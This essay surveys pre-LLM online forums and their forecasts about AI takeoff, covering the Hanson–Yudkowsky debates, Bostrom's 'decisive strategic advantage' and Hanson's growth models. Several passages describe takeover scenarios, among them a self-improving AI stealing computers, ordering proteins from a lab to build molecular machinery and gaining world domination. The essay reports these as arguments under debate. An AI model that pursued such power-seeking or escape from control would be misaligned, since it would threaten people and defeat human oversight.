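# What online communities believed about AI futures before large language models, and what held up

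## The communities and the record they left

From about 2005 to 2020, most sustained public argument about machines smarter than people took place online, on mailing lists, blogs, forums and Reddit. Programmers, economists, philosophers and science fiction readers debated when AI would match human ability, what kind of program would do it, how fast AI would advance afterwards, who would build it and whether governments would intervene. Nearly all of this came before large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, reached the public. Much of the discussion is still online and dated, so a reader in December 2026 can compare many of the old expectations with what happened.

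### The vocabulary

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI able to do most intellectual work about as well as people. Writers use different thresholds for AGI, so a forecast of it means little without knowing which threshold the forecaster used. Superintelligence means AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work.

Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. A fast takeoff lasts hours to months, while a gradual one lasts years and has large economic effects before superintelligence arrives. Vinge (2005), the novelist who popularised the term "technological singularity" for the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence, made a similar distinction in a conference talk. He described a soft takeoff that takes years, and said people may never agree on when it began or ended. A hard takeoff, in his account, takes perhaps less than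 100 hours and has no obvious precursors. People who expected a fast takeoff usually pointed to recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI and each gain helps produce the next.

A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units. A training process adjusts the strengths of the connections until the outputs fit a set of examples, so programmers do not write its rules by hand. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system. A large language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text. Today's leading AI systems are based on such models.

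### From the Extropians to Reddit

The Extropians email list, the oldest of the venues, began as the meeting place of a small movement. Max More, who had gone from Oxford to Los Angeles for a philosophy doctorate, developed the "Extropian" outlook there with Tom Morrow (The Observer, 1995). Their magazine, *Extropy*, first appeared in 1988, and the email list followed in 1991 (More, 1997, *Extropy Institute information*). The movement aimed to use technology to overcome biological, psychological and cultural limits, including death. It leaned libertarian, and *Extropy* promised its readers articles on replacing centralised government with markets and voluntary associations.

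The surviving archive of the original extropians mailing list holds about 130,000 messages by about 2,000 authors over roughly eight years, according to *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*. A successor list brings the total to 256,000 messages over 20 years. The group's members included the economist Robin Hanson, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and a young, self-taught writer on AI named Eliezer Yudkowsky. *A double feature on the extropians* credits the group with a large influence on later online intellectual culture, which is plausible given its membership.

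Yudkowsky wanted a narrower group than the Extropians and opened a mailing list for "Singularitarians". In *LIST*, Yudkowsky (1999) called the Extropians more or less its parent and passed on a repeated complaint that they spent too little time on what to do now. His next list, SL4, lasted longer. Its name stands for "Shock Level Four", the top of a scale of how startling a future technology is, and it was meant for people who were no longer startled by even the most extreme proposals. Rice, in *Timeline of the rationality community*, dates the first email to 6 February 2000, which is better evidence of when the list began than the "around 2001" in LessWrong's *history of less wrong*. Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), began in July 2000.

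SL4 was small and selective. According to its chat page, a dozen or more people were in the room at any hour, and there was considerable overlap with the Extropy Institute's rooms on the same server. In *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, Yudkowsky (2002) described SL4 as a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" list, which preferred advanced topics to repeated discussion of the basics. That policy kept the discussion moving, but it left little room for newcomers to question the basics. In *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, a participant recalls that AGI was the list's big subject and that a central question was whether it would be safe or dangerous by default. Yudkowsky argued that it would be dangerous, and the participant eventually agreed.

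In November 2006 Hanson and Yudkowsky became the main writers of Overcoming Bias, a group blog about errors in human judgement. An early snapshot of the site lists 21 contributors, among them Bostrom, the economist Justin Wolfers and several former Extropians. Hanson and Yudkowsky held their 2008 debate on takeoff there. In February 2009 Yudkowsky moved his posts to a new site, LessWrong, where readers could post and vote, and Overcoming Bias became Hanson's personal blog. Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford sponsored the new site, as Wei Dai, another former Extropian, told his own mailing list in *everything-list and the Singularity*.

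LessWrong soon became much larger than its predecessors. A member who proposed closing SL4 in 2011 thought LessWrong was about a thousand times as active. At its peak, LessWrong drew over 15,000 pageviews a day. *This LessWrong Survey had the lowest turnout since Scott's original survey* lists the turnout in the site's community surveys as 166 people in 2009, 1,090 in 2011, 1,636 in the survey reported in January 2014 and 3,083 in 2016. Turnout is only a rough guide to the site's size, since of these surveys the 2016 one had the most respondents, even though by LessWrong's own account activity peaked in 2011–13 and hit its low in 2016–17.

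By then many of the regulars had moved elsewhere, some to the growing in-person community around San Francisco and others to their own blogs. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and early LessWrong contributor, started the most widely read of those blogs, Slate Star Codex, in February 2013, and its subreddit followed a year later. The Effective Altruism Forum opened in 2014 for a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. It drew on the same readers. In an early survey of 813 self-described effective altruists, 255 had heard of the movement through LessWrong. LessWrong revived after a team led by Oliver Habryka took it over in 2017, according to *A Brief History of LessWrong*.

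Reddit let users create their own subreddits from January 2008, according to *Timeline of Reddit*, and two of these, r/singularity and r/Futurology, gave AI futures a mass audience. Alfonso, in *Meet Reddit's newest 'front page' community, r/futurology*, described r/Futurology as a two-year-old board with 163,000 subscribers and 28 moderators, founded by a user called Xenophon1. It was about to become a default subreddit, to which Reddit automatically subscribed every new user. The article is undated, but Olson (2014), in *Virality trends in reddit's default subreddits*, places a large change to the default set on 7 May 2014, which fits the article's account. A moderator, mind_bomber, later put the membership at over 3.5 million. Most of these members never chose to join, so the figure is weak evidence of how many people held any view of AI.

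r/singularity grew much later. The Hive Index's directory entry, *About r/singularity*, lists about 4.0 million members. It also lists yearly figures that appear to count new members, since they add up to roughly that total. If so, about 129,000 people joined from 2013 to 2021, and 1.6 million joined in 2023 alone. About 97 percent of today's members would have arrived after 2021, so the board's current mood is no guide to what its members believed in 2015.

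The Reddit boards had some contact with the older circle. Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Singularity Institute, took questions on r/Futurology in 2012 and mentioned that he had made the board's header image for his own ebook. mind_bomber tried to recruit LessWrong users, telling them they were exactly the sort of people r/Futurology wanted. But far more people overlapped along the line from the Extropians through SL4 and Overcoming Bias to LessWrong. When writers at all four places agree, they are often the same people, so their agreement should not count as four separate opinions.

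### Five dates for placing a post

A prediction about neural networks from 2010 is worth more than the same prediction from 2017, because the evidence had changed. Five events mark the main changes:

- In 2012 a neural network from the University of Toronto won the ImageNet image recognition contest by a wide margin, and researchers turned to neural networks in large numbers.
- In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program by the London company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go.
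- In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several plausible paragraphs on a given opening.
- In 2020 OpenAI followed it with GPT-3, more than a hundred times larger, which could attempt many tasks after seeing a few examples in its instructions.
- On 30 November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, and large language models became a consumer product.

### How to score a forum belief

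A prediction can be scored only if it has a date and an outcome clear enough for its author and critics to agree on whether it happened. Many forum beliefs lack a clear outcome. Vinge allowed that people could dispute when a soft takeoff began and ended, which means they could also dispute whether one had happened. Conditional claims are also hard to score. The claim "Once AI reaches human level, superintelligence will follow within a week" cannot turn out false until AI reaches human level, and people disagree about what that level is.

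A correct prediction may still be weak evidence for the theory behind it. Its strength as evidence depends on how much more likely that theory made the event than rival theories did. Suppose people with view A gave an event a 60 percent chance and people with view B gave it 20 percent. If the event happens, the odds in favour of A over B should triple, because 60 divided by 20 is three. If it doesn't, the odds should halve, because A's holders gave that outcome 40 percent and B's holders gave it 80. If both sides gave the same figure, the event is not evidence for either view. Hardly anyone on these forums doubted that a computer would some day beat the best Go players, so AlphaGo's victory alone favours nobody. A correct forecast of the year or the method could have earned some credit.

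Commenters rarely gave probabilities. In September 1998 Vinge ranked the possible futures for the Extropians list from most to least probable, with a very hard takeoff first and no singularity at all second. He attached no numbers, so he might have given the first an 80 percent chance or a 30 percent one. Hanson complained in the same exchange that lots of people expected big, fast change but few agreed on what it would be. For most posts, a reader has to judge from the wording how much the outcome would have surprised the writer, and knowing the outcome can easily bias that judgement.

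### What the record leaves out

Some 2,000 people wrote to the original Extropians list, but the usual list of notable members has only eleven names. Those eleven became notable partly through what they did later, and people now quote, index and reprint their old messages. MIRI turned the 2008 debate into an ebook, and Yudkowsky's early blog posts also became a book. Nobody has published a similar collection for an anonymous commenter who disagreed with both sides, even though such a commenter may have been right. LessWrong's current voting system adds to the bias toward prominent members by giving more weight to votes from members with high scores.

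Other parts of the record are missing. Most links in the Extropians archive no longer work, and a gap of about a year and a half separates the original list's archive from its successor's. A well-known critic of MIRI who wrote on Tumblr as su3su2u1 deleted the account in 2016, along with the criticism posted there, after admitting to using other pseudonyms and lying about personal details. A good deal of argument also moved into houses and offices after 2013 and left no text. Some people kept quiet on purpose. One LessWrong commenter has recalled writing little about AI on the programmers' forum Hacker News in 2015, for fear that warning about AI's danger would make it attractive to people who like power.

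The group was also narrow. Among the 558 people who answered LessWrong's 2023 survey, the median age was 29 and more than half worked in computing. The survey was taken after the years in question and only a small share of users answered it, but there is no sign that the earlier membership was broader.

### Two attempts to measure the discussion

Analysing posts in bulk is one way to avoid giving famous names too much weight. Yang, Han and Diesner (2025), in *Topics, Temporal Patterns, and Network Characteristics of AI-Related Discourse on Reddit*, analysed 26 AI-related subreddits from 2005 to early 2023. They used topic modelling, a statistical method that groups words which tend to occur together, and then mapped who replied to whom around each topic. Some topics vanished over time (self-driving cars), some were briefly popular (the Metaverse), some came back (civilisation and AI) and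 some were new and growing (the replacement of workers). Discussions of the vanishing and short-lived topics lacked spread, depth and controversy, whereas discussions of most returning and growing topics had at least one of the three. The period is well suited to studying the pre-ChatGPT forums, but the topics don't show what people predicted, since posts about self-driving cars could come from believers or sceptics.

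Another group of researchers studied LessWrong itself, using 884 posts tagged "ai-risk" or "alignment" from 30 November 2021 to 30 November 2023, a year either side of ChatGPT's release. After reading a sample closely, they distinguished "abstract" risk, such as a future superintelligence that escapes control, from "tangible" risk, such as criminals who use an existing model to write malware. They then wrote 32 example sentences for each kind and used a program to assign every post to the kind it resembled more. Three people also classified 40 posts by hand. The program matched their agreed verdict 85 percent of the time, while any two of them agreed about 80 percent of the time.

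The share of posts about tangible risk rose from 28.5 percent before ChatGPT to 39.5 percent after it. There was still a shift of about 0.4 standard deviations after excluding posts that were hard for the program to classify. The release of GPT-4, OpenAI's next major model, in March 2023 coincided with a smaller shift in the same direction, which faded under the strictest settings. Most contributors wrote about both kinds of risk, so the researchers concluded that a single community had changed its emphasis rather than split into camps.

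The change may be smaller than it appears. At least one of the model sentences for tangible risk mentions ChatGPT by name, which no post could have done before the product existed, so the program may have counted some new vocabulary as new concern. Even on the published figures, abstract risk remained the subject of about 60 percent of posts after the release. The study also covers only 2021 to 2023, so it shows how LessWrong's users responded to large language models but not what they had expected in the fifteen years before.

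## The case for a sudden takeoff by one project

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any person at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a better machine, which could build a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky gave the forums their most detailed version of the idea. He added that the explosion could start from a machine much less capable than Good's, and that it would probably happen inside one project, which would leave the rest of the world far behind. The forums called an explosion inside one project a "local takeoff".

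### The debates of 2008 and 2011

Hanson opened the main exchange on Overcoming Bias on 12 November 2008. He described an imaginary company, UberTool, that uses its own tools to improve its tools until it can take over most industries, and asked what would persuade an investor to believe in it. By 15 December he and Yudkowsky had written about fifty posts between them, and Carl Shulman and James Miller had added a few more. Scott Alexander, who had discovered the community a few months earlier, recalls in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that thousands of blog readers watched. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the posts and takes its name from "foom", the forums' sound effect for a sudden takeoff.

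Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed that machines would eventually do most of the world's thinking and that growth could then become very fast. They disagreed about whether a single AI that started small could outgrow everyone else put together. Hanson thought this very unlikely because he expected machines all over the economy to improve together, but he granted that Yudkowsky might be right and that somebody should work on the possibility.

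Yudkowsky and Hanson debated in person in June 2011 at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm. Yudkowsky defended the motion that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the first farmers or industrialists had of theirs. The audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 before the debate and Hanson by 33 to 32 after it. Twenty fewer people took a side at the end, so the debate mainly made the audience less sure.

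### The argument step by step

Yudkowsky's case starts from a distinction between a mind's content, which is the facts, skills and routines it knows, and its architecture, which is the machinery it learns with. In a December 2008 list of his positions, he wrote that intelligence is about being able to learn lots of things, not about knowing them, and that architecture is mostly a matter of deep insights. His example of an insight was the Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with probabilities attached, which lets a program reason from evidence back to causes. If he was right, programmers who understood learning well enough could leave out most of the content, and the machine would learn it from the internet.

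At Jane Street, Yudkowsky guessed that researchers needed about ten more insights of that size to build a mind. He ruled out one and a thousand, and thought a hundred unlikely. He based this on comparing what cognitive scientists understood with what they did not, and admitted it was more a sense than a calculation. Later that evening, Hanson said that an AI in a basement would need a whole series of powerful architectural tricks to beat the rest of the world, and Yudkowsky replied that it might need just one or two.

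The argument for a fast takeoff was that an AI could redesign itself. Natural selection built brains, but brains did not improve natural selection. Humans then built up science and technology, and discoveries led to more discoveries, but nobody could use them to redesign the brain. A seed AI, meaning a program designed to start out modest and rewrite itself into something much more intelligent, would apply each improvement to the search for the next one. Yudkowsky compared this to reinvesting the interest on a bond instead of spending it.

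He also listed advantages that no brain has. An AI could read and change every part of itself, run controlled experiments on its own thinking and copy whatever worked. It could rent or steal more computers. Its chips would run at about two billion cycles a second, compared with about 200 for a neuron. A mind that thought a million times faster than a person would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds. It would do 2,400 years' worth, the time since Socrates, in about 21 hours, though Yudkowsky told the audience it would take eight. Hanson pointed out that every project could use the same chips, so they would not give any one project a lead.

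In 2008 a commenter called luzr questioned the self-rewriting step, suspecting that an AI's code would be short and already well optimised by people. The AI's mind, luzr thought, would be a vast mass of numbers produced by learning, which the AI might understand no better than people understand their own brains. That is a fair description of a large neural network. Another commenter replied that an AI able to write a better AI could do so, whether or not anyone called the result "self-improvement".

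Yudkowsky expected people to do most of the work of improving the AI at first, perhaps for years. At some point, the AI's own contributions would be enough to keep the improvement going. He thought this would happen, at the latest, once an AI could write its own textbook of AI theory. He then expected a jump, on a timescale of "weeks or hours", to an AI far smarter than anything else around. To show how such an AI could gain physical power, he imagined it working out how proteins fold, emailing DNA sequences to a laboratory that returns finished proteins within 72 hours, and using the proteins to build molecular machinery.

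Yudkowsky wrote in the December 2008 list that a takeoff of two years, rather than weeks, would still support the argument. Hanson replied that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have another year to destroy it, and Yudkowsky answered that earlier projects had kept secrets for two years. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) allowed anything from seconds to years between the start of sustained self-improvement and superintelligence. This makes his forecast harder to score, since a two-year takeoff is not fast by the usual definition. He held more firmly to the claim that one project would probably go through the takeoff alone.

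He expected a single winner mainly because he thought self-improvement would bring large enough returns to turn even a small lead into a huge one. A lesser reason was that AI projects shared so little. Each team tended to write its own code, and one program could rarely use what another had learned. He compared the projects to species, which cannot borrow each other's genes. Poorer countries can catch up by importing knowledge from richer ones, but chimpanzees could not import human brain improvements and fell further behind. If AI projects were equally closed, a leader could turn a one-week lead into a gap no rival could close. But chess programs had improved faster once their programmers began sharing code, and by 2013 this had helped persuade him that a shared takeoff was "not completely unthinkable".

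### The evidence from biology

Yudkowsky relied most on the comparison between humans and chimpanzees. Their ancestors and ours separated about five million years ago, which he considered too short a time for evolution to build complex new machinery. Chimpanzee brains are about a quarter the size of human brains and have almost the same areas. He inferred that a fairly small change in design separates humans, who have landed on the Moon, from chimpanzees, which play no part in the economy. He also saw no sign that intelligence had become much harder to improve as our ancestors evolved. By his reading of the fossil record, the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*.

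But humans also gained language, which let them build up knowledge over generations. In 2013 Yudkowsky took seriously the possibility that much of the human advantage came from this one-time gain. If so, another small change in design might not produce another leap. He had also told the Jane Street audience that both sides were more or less reasoning from a single example.

Yudkowsky's second piece of evidence was the size of the genome. Human DNA holds about 750 megabytes, and he estimated that at least 90 percent of it is junk. That leaves at most 75 megabytes, with about 30,000 genes, to specify the whole body. He said the brain is not a very complicated artefact compared with Windows Vista, so he doubted that it depends on a thousand deep insights. This is a reasonable argument about how much design a newborn's brain can contain, but it doesn't show how much of an adult's ability comes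 from years of learning after birth, which was the point in dispute.

He also argued that natural selection, which designed the brain, is simple and very slow. It has no foresight, and by one estimate he cited, it adds about one bit of information to a species' genes per generation. A mutation that improves fitness by 3 percent needs about 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000, while a programmer can design a mechanism with hundreds of working parts in a day. If such a crude process could produce human minds, he reasoned, engineers should be able to do it much faster, and an AI faster still. But evolution also had enormous resources. Yudkowsky quoted an estimate that the search took 10^30 to 10^40 organisms, and added that the true requirement could be far higher, because nobody is around to observe the planets where evolution failed to produce intelligent life.

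Finally, he thought the human mind left plenty of room for improvement. Psychologists had catalogued about a hundred ways people go wrong on simple-looking problems, and most people cannot multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads. Hanson did not think that spotting flaws showed they would be easy to fix. He wrote that he could tell a car's bumper was too heavy without having any idea how to make a car.

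### The growth model

Whether self-improvement explodes or stalls depends on how each gain affects the next one. A simple equation separates the possibilities. Let *I* be an AI's intelligence on some scale, and suppose that it grows at the rate

d*I*/d*t* = *c* × *I*^*k*

Here *c* sets the overall pace, and *k* describes how strongly extra intelligence speeds up further improvement. If *k* is 1, growth is exponential, and every doubling takes the same time. If *k* is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before. If *k* is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and *I* reaches infinity in a finite time.

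Suppose *k* = 2, *I* starts at 1 and *c* is 1 per year. The solution is *I* = 1/(1 − *t*), with *t* in years. Intelligence reaches 2 after six months, 4 after nine months and 100 with less than four days of the year left. It becomes infinite at exactly one year. Yudkowsky expected physical limits to stop the growth eventually, but far above the human level.

The next table uses the same starting point and the same *c* for several values of *k*.

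| *k* | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 12 | 36 |
| 0.9 | 2.6 | 58 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 148 | about 22,000 |
| 1.1 | 2.9 | 1,024 | infinite |
| 2 | infinite | – | – |

After one year, an observer would struggle to tell 0.9 from 1.1. After ten years, 0.9 gives a thousandfold gain, while 1.1 gives a gain with no limit. The two sides could therefore accept the same history and expect very different futures, and nobody in 2008 had a self-improving AI to measure.

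There was no agreed scale for *I* either. A chess program's rating rises roughly linearly as its computing power grows exponentially, so whether its progress looks linear or exponential depends on which of the two is measured.

In December 2008 Yudkowsky argued, without measuring anything, that a self-improving AI would advance at a human pace only if its returns diminished at exactly the right rate. He called this the soft takeoff "keyhole" and thought an AI would almost certainly miss it, by either stalling or improving explosively. A commenter named Phil objected that if Yudkowsky could not predict the path in numbers, he could not accept that a takeoff might last an hour or a day but rule out six months. Yudkowsky replied that astronomers can estimate how small a target an asteroid must pass through to hit Earth without knowing its exact path.

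That is true of asteroids, but the keyhole looks wider than he suggested. In the table, any *k* between 0.9 and 1.1 gives years of growth before anything becomes infinite, and a smaller *c* makes growth slower still. Even with *k* = 2, growth would take a century to become infinite if *c* were 0.01 per year. A sudden takeoff needs a large enough *c* as well as a high *k*, and nobody knew either number.

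Yudkowsky returned to the problem in 2013 with a comparison from nuclear physics. He also used the letter *k*, but for the average number of new neutrons that each neutron in a uranium pile produces. A constant value above 1 gives exponential growth, which is the *k* = 1 case in the equation above. In the first man-made chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, the value was 1.0006 and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. It grew this slowly because a small share of the neutrons came out late. With the same value but no late neutrons, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. In the same way, he thought, an AI that could reinvest its gains at once would take off much faster than one that had to wait for new chip factories.

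Yudkowsky described three outcomes: a fizzle, a steady burn like ordinary economic growth, and an explosion. He expected the explosion, but he did not think anyone could calculate it as the physicist Enrico Fermi had calculated the Chicago nuclear chain reaction. Five years into the debate, nobody had a good grasp of its central quantity, how hard minds are to improve. The historical record did not settle the matter, since Intel's chips had improved faster than its research spending grew, while the number of scientific papers doubled about every 27 years without any obvious acceleration in the rate of change. He concluded that no single law covered all these cases and proposed that each side write down its assumed growth curves so that others could test them against history.

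### Bostrom's durations and the decisive lead

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument to a much wider public, and LessWrong members went through it in a weekly reading group. Bostrom described the speed of a takeoff as the effort and skill going into improving the AI, divided by how hard the AI is to improve. If the AI does most of the work itself, that effort and skill increase as it becomes more capable. The speed then depends on whether further improvements become harder at the same time, which is the question about *k* in another form.

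Bostrom sorted takeoffs by duration. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. Others drew the lines differently, so Yudkowsky's two-year takeoff counts as moderate in this scheme, as does much of what forum members called gradual.

Bostrom's other widely used term was "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough for one project to achieve complete world domination. A project is more likely to gain one if the takeoff is short compared with its lead over the nearest rival. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States. With a gap of that size, a takeoff of a few days would be over before the second project began its own, while in a takeoff lasting decades many projects would advance together. Bostrom thought a moderate takeoff could have either result. Hanson and Yudkowsky had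 agreed at Jane Street that, other things equal, a faster takeoff is more likely to be local. Hanson added that the growth rate of the rest of the economy also matters, because a year is a long time if the world economy doubles every month.

### The missing precedent

Hanson's most damaging objection was that no single insight had ever let a small group outgrow the world. His main example was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, years ahead of almost everyone else. If a few key ideas and a head start were enough, the team should have outgrown everyone else. Instead it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up, and its tools had not made the team radically productive, even at improving those tools. Self-modifying software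 had done no better. Eurisko, a program by Douglas Lenat that Yudkowsky admired, improved itself for a while and then stalled.

Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's feedback loop was too weak because better tools helped the team somewhat but left their brains the same. He offered human evolution and the origin of life as the real precedents. When humans appeared, one new brain architecture began producing in hours the kind of content that had taken millions of years to produce through natural selection, and species without that architecture could not compete.

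In 2013 Yudkowsky also addressed the fact that no AI had yet taken off, even though researchers kept building programs that combined more computing power with cleverer methods than any before them. He therefore put the chance that the next such program would take off at well under 50 percent, but thought the chance that one would do so over the following decades was much higher. Hanson accepted that something exceptional had happened to humans. He attributed it to culture, which let people pass on what they had learned, and asked how many more changes of that size were left to find.

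## The case for a gradual takeoff shared across the economy

Hanson expected machines to take over most of the world's work, and he thought the economy might then double in weeks. But he expected the gains to spread through trade and copying, as they had after earlier revolutions, so no single project would control the future. In his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, he gave a less than 1 percent chance that one hand-coded AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He guessed that Yudkowsky's figure was over 10 percent.

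Hanson had spent nine years as a computer researcher, but on this question he relied mostly on the economics of growth and innovation. He influenced many people who disagreed with him. In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), Scott Alexander recalled that his first reaction to Hanson's ideas was "No way! Impossible!" and wrote that Hanson had since influenced his thinking more than almost anyone else.

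### Thousands of small insights

Hanson doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have saved Engelbart's team. He wrote that useful tools need thousands of small ideas as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually accumulate in a large community of builders and users.

Hanson made the same point about cities in 2010. By one estimate, the land in and around New York was worth $5.5 trillion in 2002 and $28 trillion in 2006. Most of that value came from how the city was organised, which nobody fully understood. In principle, a team with a deep theory of cities could build a better one on cheap land, earn trillions and spend the money on even better theories. Hanson wrote that nobody worries about this because making a city work is mostly a matter of getting many details right. He thought minds were similar, with so many interdependent parts that nobody could safely redesign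 them all at once.

The comparison assumes that minds resemble cities, which Yudkowsky denied. In *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, an interview by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, Hanson argued more generally that intelligence probably improves through many small advances, as organisms and industries do, even though academic fields often reduce their subjects to simple essences. He also thought human language and culture came from several modest brain improvements rather than one new architecture.

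Hanson tried to quantify the rival view. Twenty insights that each doubled an AI's effectiveness would multiply it by about a million, and he thought a takeover would need far more, perhaps sixty doublings. Yudkowsky answered that, after some years of slower work, an AI would need to improve between a hundredfold and a millionfold to reach advanced nanotechnology, so twenty doublings would be enough. The dispute was therefore more about how quickly one team could find the insights, and whether it could keep them to itself, than about the size of the gain.

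### Content, standards and copying

Yudkowsky thought a mind's architecture mattered most, while Hanson thought its content did. Hanson's example was Cyc, a project in which Douglas Lenat's team entered common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. Lenat had concluded from his earlier program Eurisko that architecture was overrated. He thought AIs learned slowly because they knew so little.

Yudkowsky considered Cyc's knowledge almost entirely fake. He argued that if someone replaced its English words with random symbols, Cyc would still understand a little simple mathematics but nothing about the real world. Hanson replied that the same change would stop a person from holding a conversation. He also used "content" broadly, to include facts such as the capital of France and anything within an architecture that helps a mind direct its attention well, such as the expectations babies are born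 with. He wrote that an AI would have to "inherit big chunks of the vast human content heritage" and that Bayes' rule alone would not get it very far.

If content matters most, a newcomer does better by joining a group that shares its content than by starting from scratch. Yudkowsky had objected that AI projects could hardly use one another's knowledge. Hanson thought this would change as the technology matured. New technologies usually start in many incompatible forms, as cars did when some ran on steam, and then makers settle on common designs. Competitors then concentrate on small variations and can use one another's improvements. He thought AI researchers had neglected compatibility because they wanted to write papers, and that companies with customers would try much harder to match standards.

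Hanson supported his view with examples from history. Early life left no trace of any rivals, and humans left chimpanzees far behind, because innovations could hardly pass between such different creatures. Early farmers and industrialists had much smaller leads because information leaked to their neighbours. Hanson listed about fifteen conditions that affect how far the leading competitor gets ahead. Leaks, shared standards and trade between competitors narrow the gap, while designs that depend on a few crucial choices widen it. Yudkowsky agreed with every item and added some of his own, including how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. They still disagreed about whether AI would meet the conditions for a local takeoff.

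Hanson thought many AI developers would most likely have paying customers, use common architectures and share content. The AI industry as a whole might then grow very quickly, but no one project would get vastly ahead. If people still feared a lopsided race, he suggested, rival projects could buy shares in each other.

### The record of economic growth

In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a June 1998 message to the Extropians, Hanson (1998) wrote that the world economy was doubling about every 15 years and might switch to a faster growth mode within the next 50 years or so. He put the new doubling time at between one month and four years.

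Hanson set out the argument behind this in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998). He used 54 estimates of world output covering two million years, mostly from the economic historian Brad De Long, who had inferred the older figures from population. David Roodman of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy credits Hanson as the first to study output, rather than population, over such a long period. Hanson described history as a series of "growth modes", each with its own steady doubling time, and fitted two models to the data. The first added the modes together, and the second, which he preferred, also allowed some transitions to be more gradual than others.

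| Growth mode | Doubling time, simple model | Doubling time, preferred model |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years |
| Next mode | 0.05 to 4 years | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks |

The simple model also needs an extra mode between farming and industry, with a doubling time of 58 years. In the preferred model, the change to industry was still under way, so actual output took about 15 years to double rather than 6.3.

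Hanson projected the next growth mode by assuming that it would speed up growth about as much as earlier ones had. In the preferred model, farming output doubled about 246 times as fast as foraging output, and industrial output about 144 times as fast as farming output. For a third ratio, he used the largest animal brains before humans, which doubled in size every 34 million years. Foraging output doubled about 152 times as fast. Dividing industrial output's doubling time of 6.3 years by each ratio gives a doubling time of between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks for the next mode. An economy that doubled every two weeks would grow about 67-million-fold in a year.

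Three ratios are very little evidence, and one of them compares brain size with economic output, which Hanson acknowledged are not directly comparable. His preferred model also did badly on timing. If industry had lasted for as many doublings as foraging or farming, the next mode would have begun in 1976 or 1996, both before he revised the paper in 2000. The simple model gave dates of 1963, 2032 and 2066.

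It is also unclear whether growth really came in steps. Hanson's models each had an average error of less than 2 percent, compared with 10 percent for a single curve that accelerates continuously. But that curve was a weak alternative because it reached infinity in 2004. In *A note on historical economic growth* (Cold Takes), Holden Karnofsky accepts that growth has been by far the fastest since the Industrial Revolution, but thinks either a new growth mode or continuous acceleration could explain it. If growth accelerated continuously, history gives less reason to expect another sudden jump of a hundredfold or more.

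Hanson continued to forecast much faster growth, but moved the date from within about 50 years to within a few centuries. In a later version of the paper, Hanson wrote of a doubling time in days. In a more recent statement, quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, Hanson said the transition would probably occur in the next few centuries and last roughly a decade, after which the economy may double every few months or faster.

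### Why Hanson expected emulations first

Hanson thought that computer simulations of particular scanned human brains, known as whole brain emulations and which he called "ems", would probably arrive before hand-built AI. In 2008 he estimated from trends that ems would arrive between about 2028 and 2068. He based his estimate for hand-built AI on its slow progress so far and on the view of most older researchers that success was many decades away. The two ranges could overlap, so he offered the order as a guess.

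Emulation also suited his view that content matters most, because an accurate copy of a brain would contain everything its owner had learned, even if nobody understood how. Yudkowsky disliked any plan to build AI without understanding intelligence, but he granted that duplicating the brain part by part would eventually work.

Hanson considered how a race to emulate the human brain might go. Once a project with a 1 percent chance of success cost less than a billion dollars, he expected dozens of groups to try. Most would fail within a decade. The first success would attract enormous investment. He doubted that the leader would be much more than a year ahead, because he could not imagine many different ways to emulate a brain. The leader would then have to make its emulations cheaper than human workers, mostly through many small savings. Winning over regulators and customers could take months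 or years more. He thought the leading country might at most dominate the world as Britain once had.

Carl Shulman thought the leading project could scan a few loyal experts and run millions of copies of them at high speed, all starting with the same aims. The copies could monitor one another and return to earlier saved versions if their values drifted. Hanson replied that projects seeking profit would choose people to scan mainly for their sanity and earning power, and that even twins fight. Shulman doubted that profit would decide who was scanned, since he expected any American or Chinese president who understood the issues to nationalise such a company. Hanson was relying on leaks to keep the race close, so Shulman's scenario is a serious problem for his argument, because workers with identical loyalties would probably leak less.

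### Christiano's version for machine learning

Machine learning then progressed much faster than brain emulation, which made Hanson's scenario seem less relevant. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the "gradualist torch" passed to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. In *Takeoff speeds* (24 February 2018), Christiano restated the case without relying on emulations. He argued that AGI would probably arrive through a continuous, widely shared acceleration, not a breakthrough in one small group.

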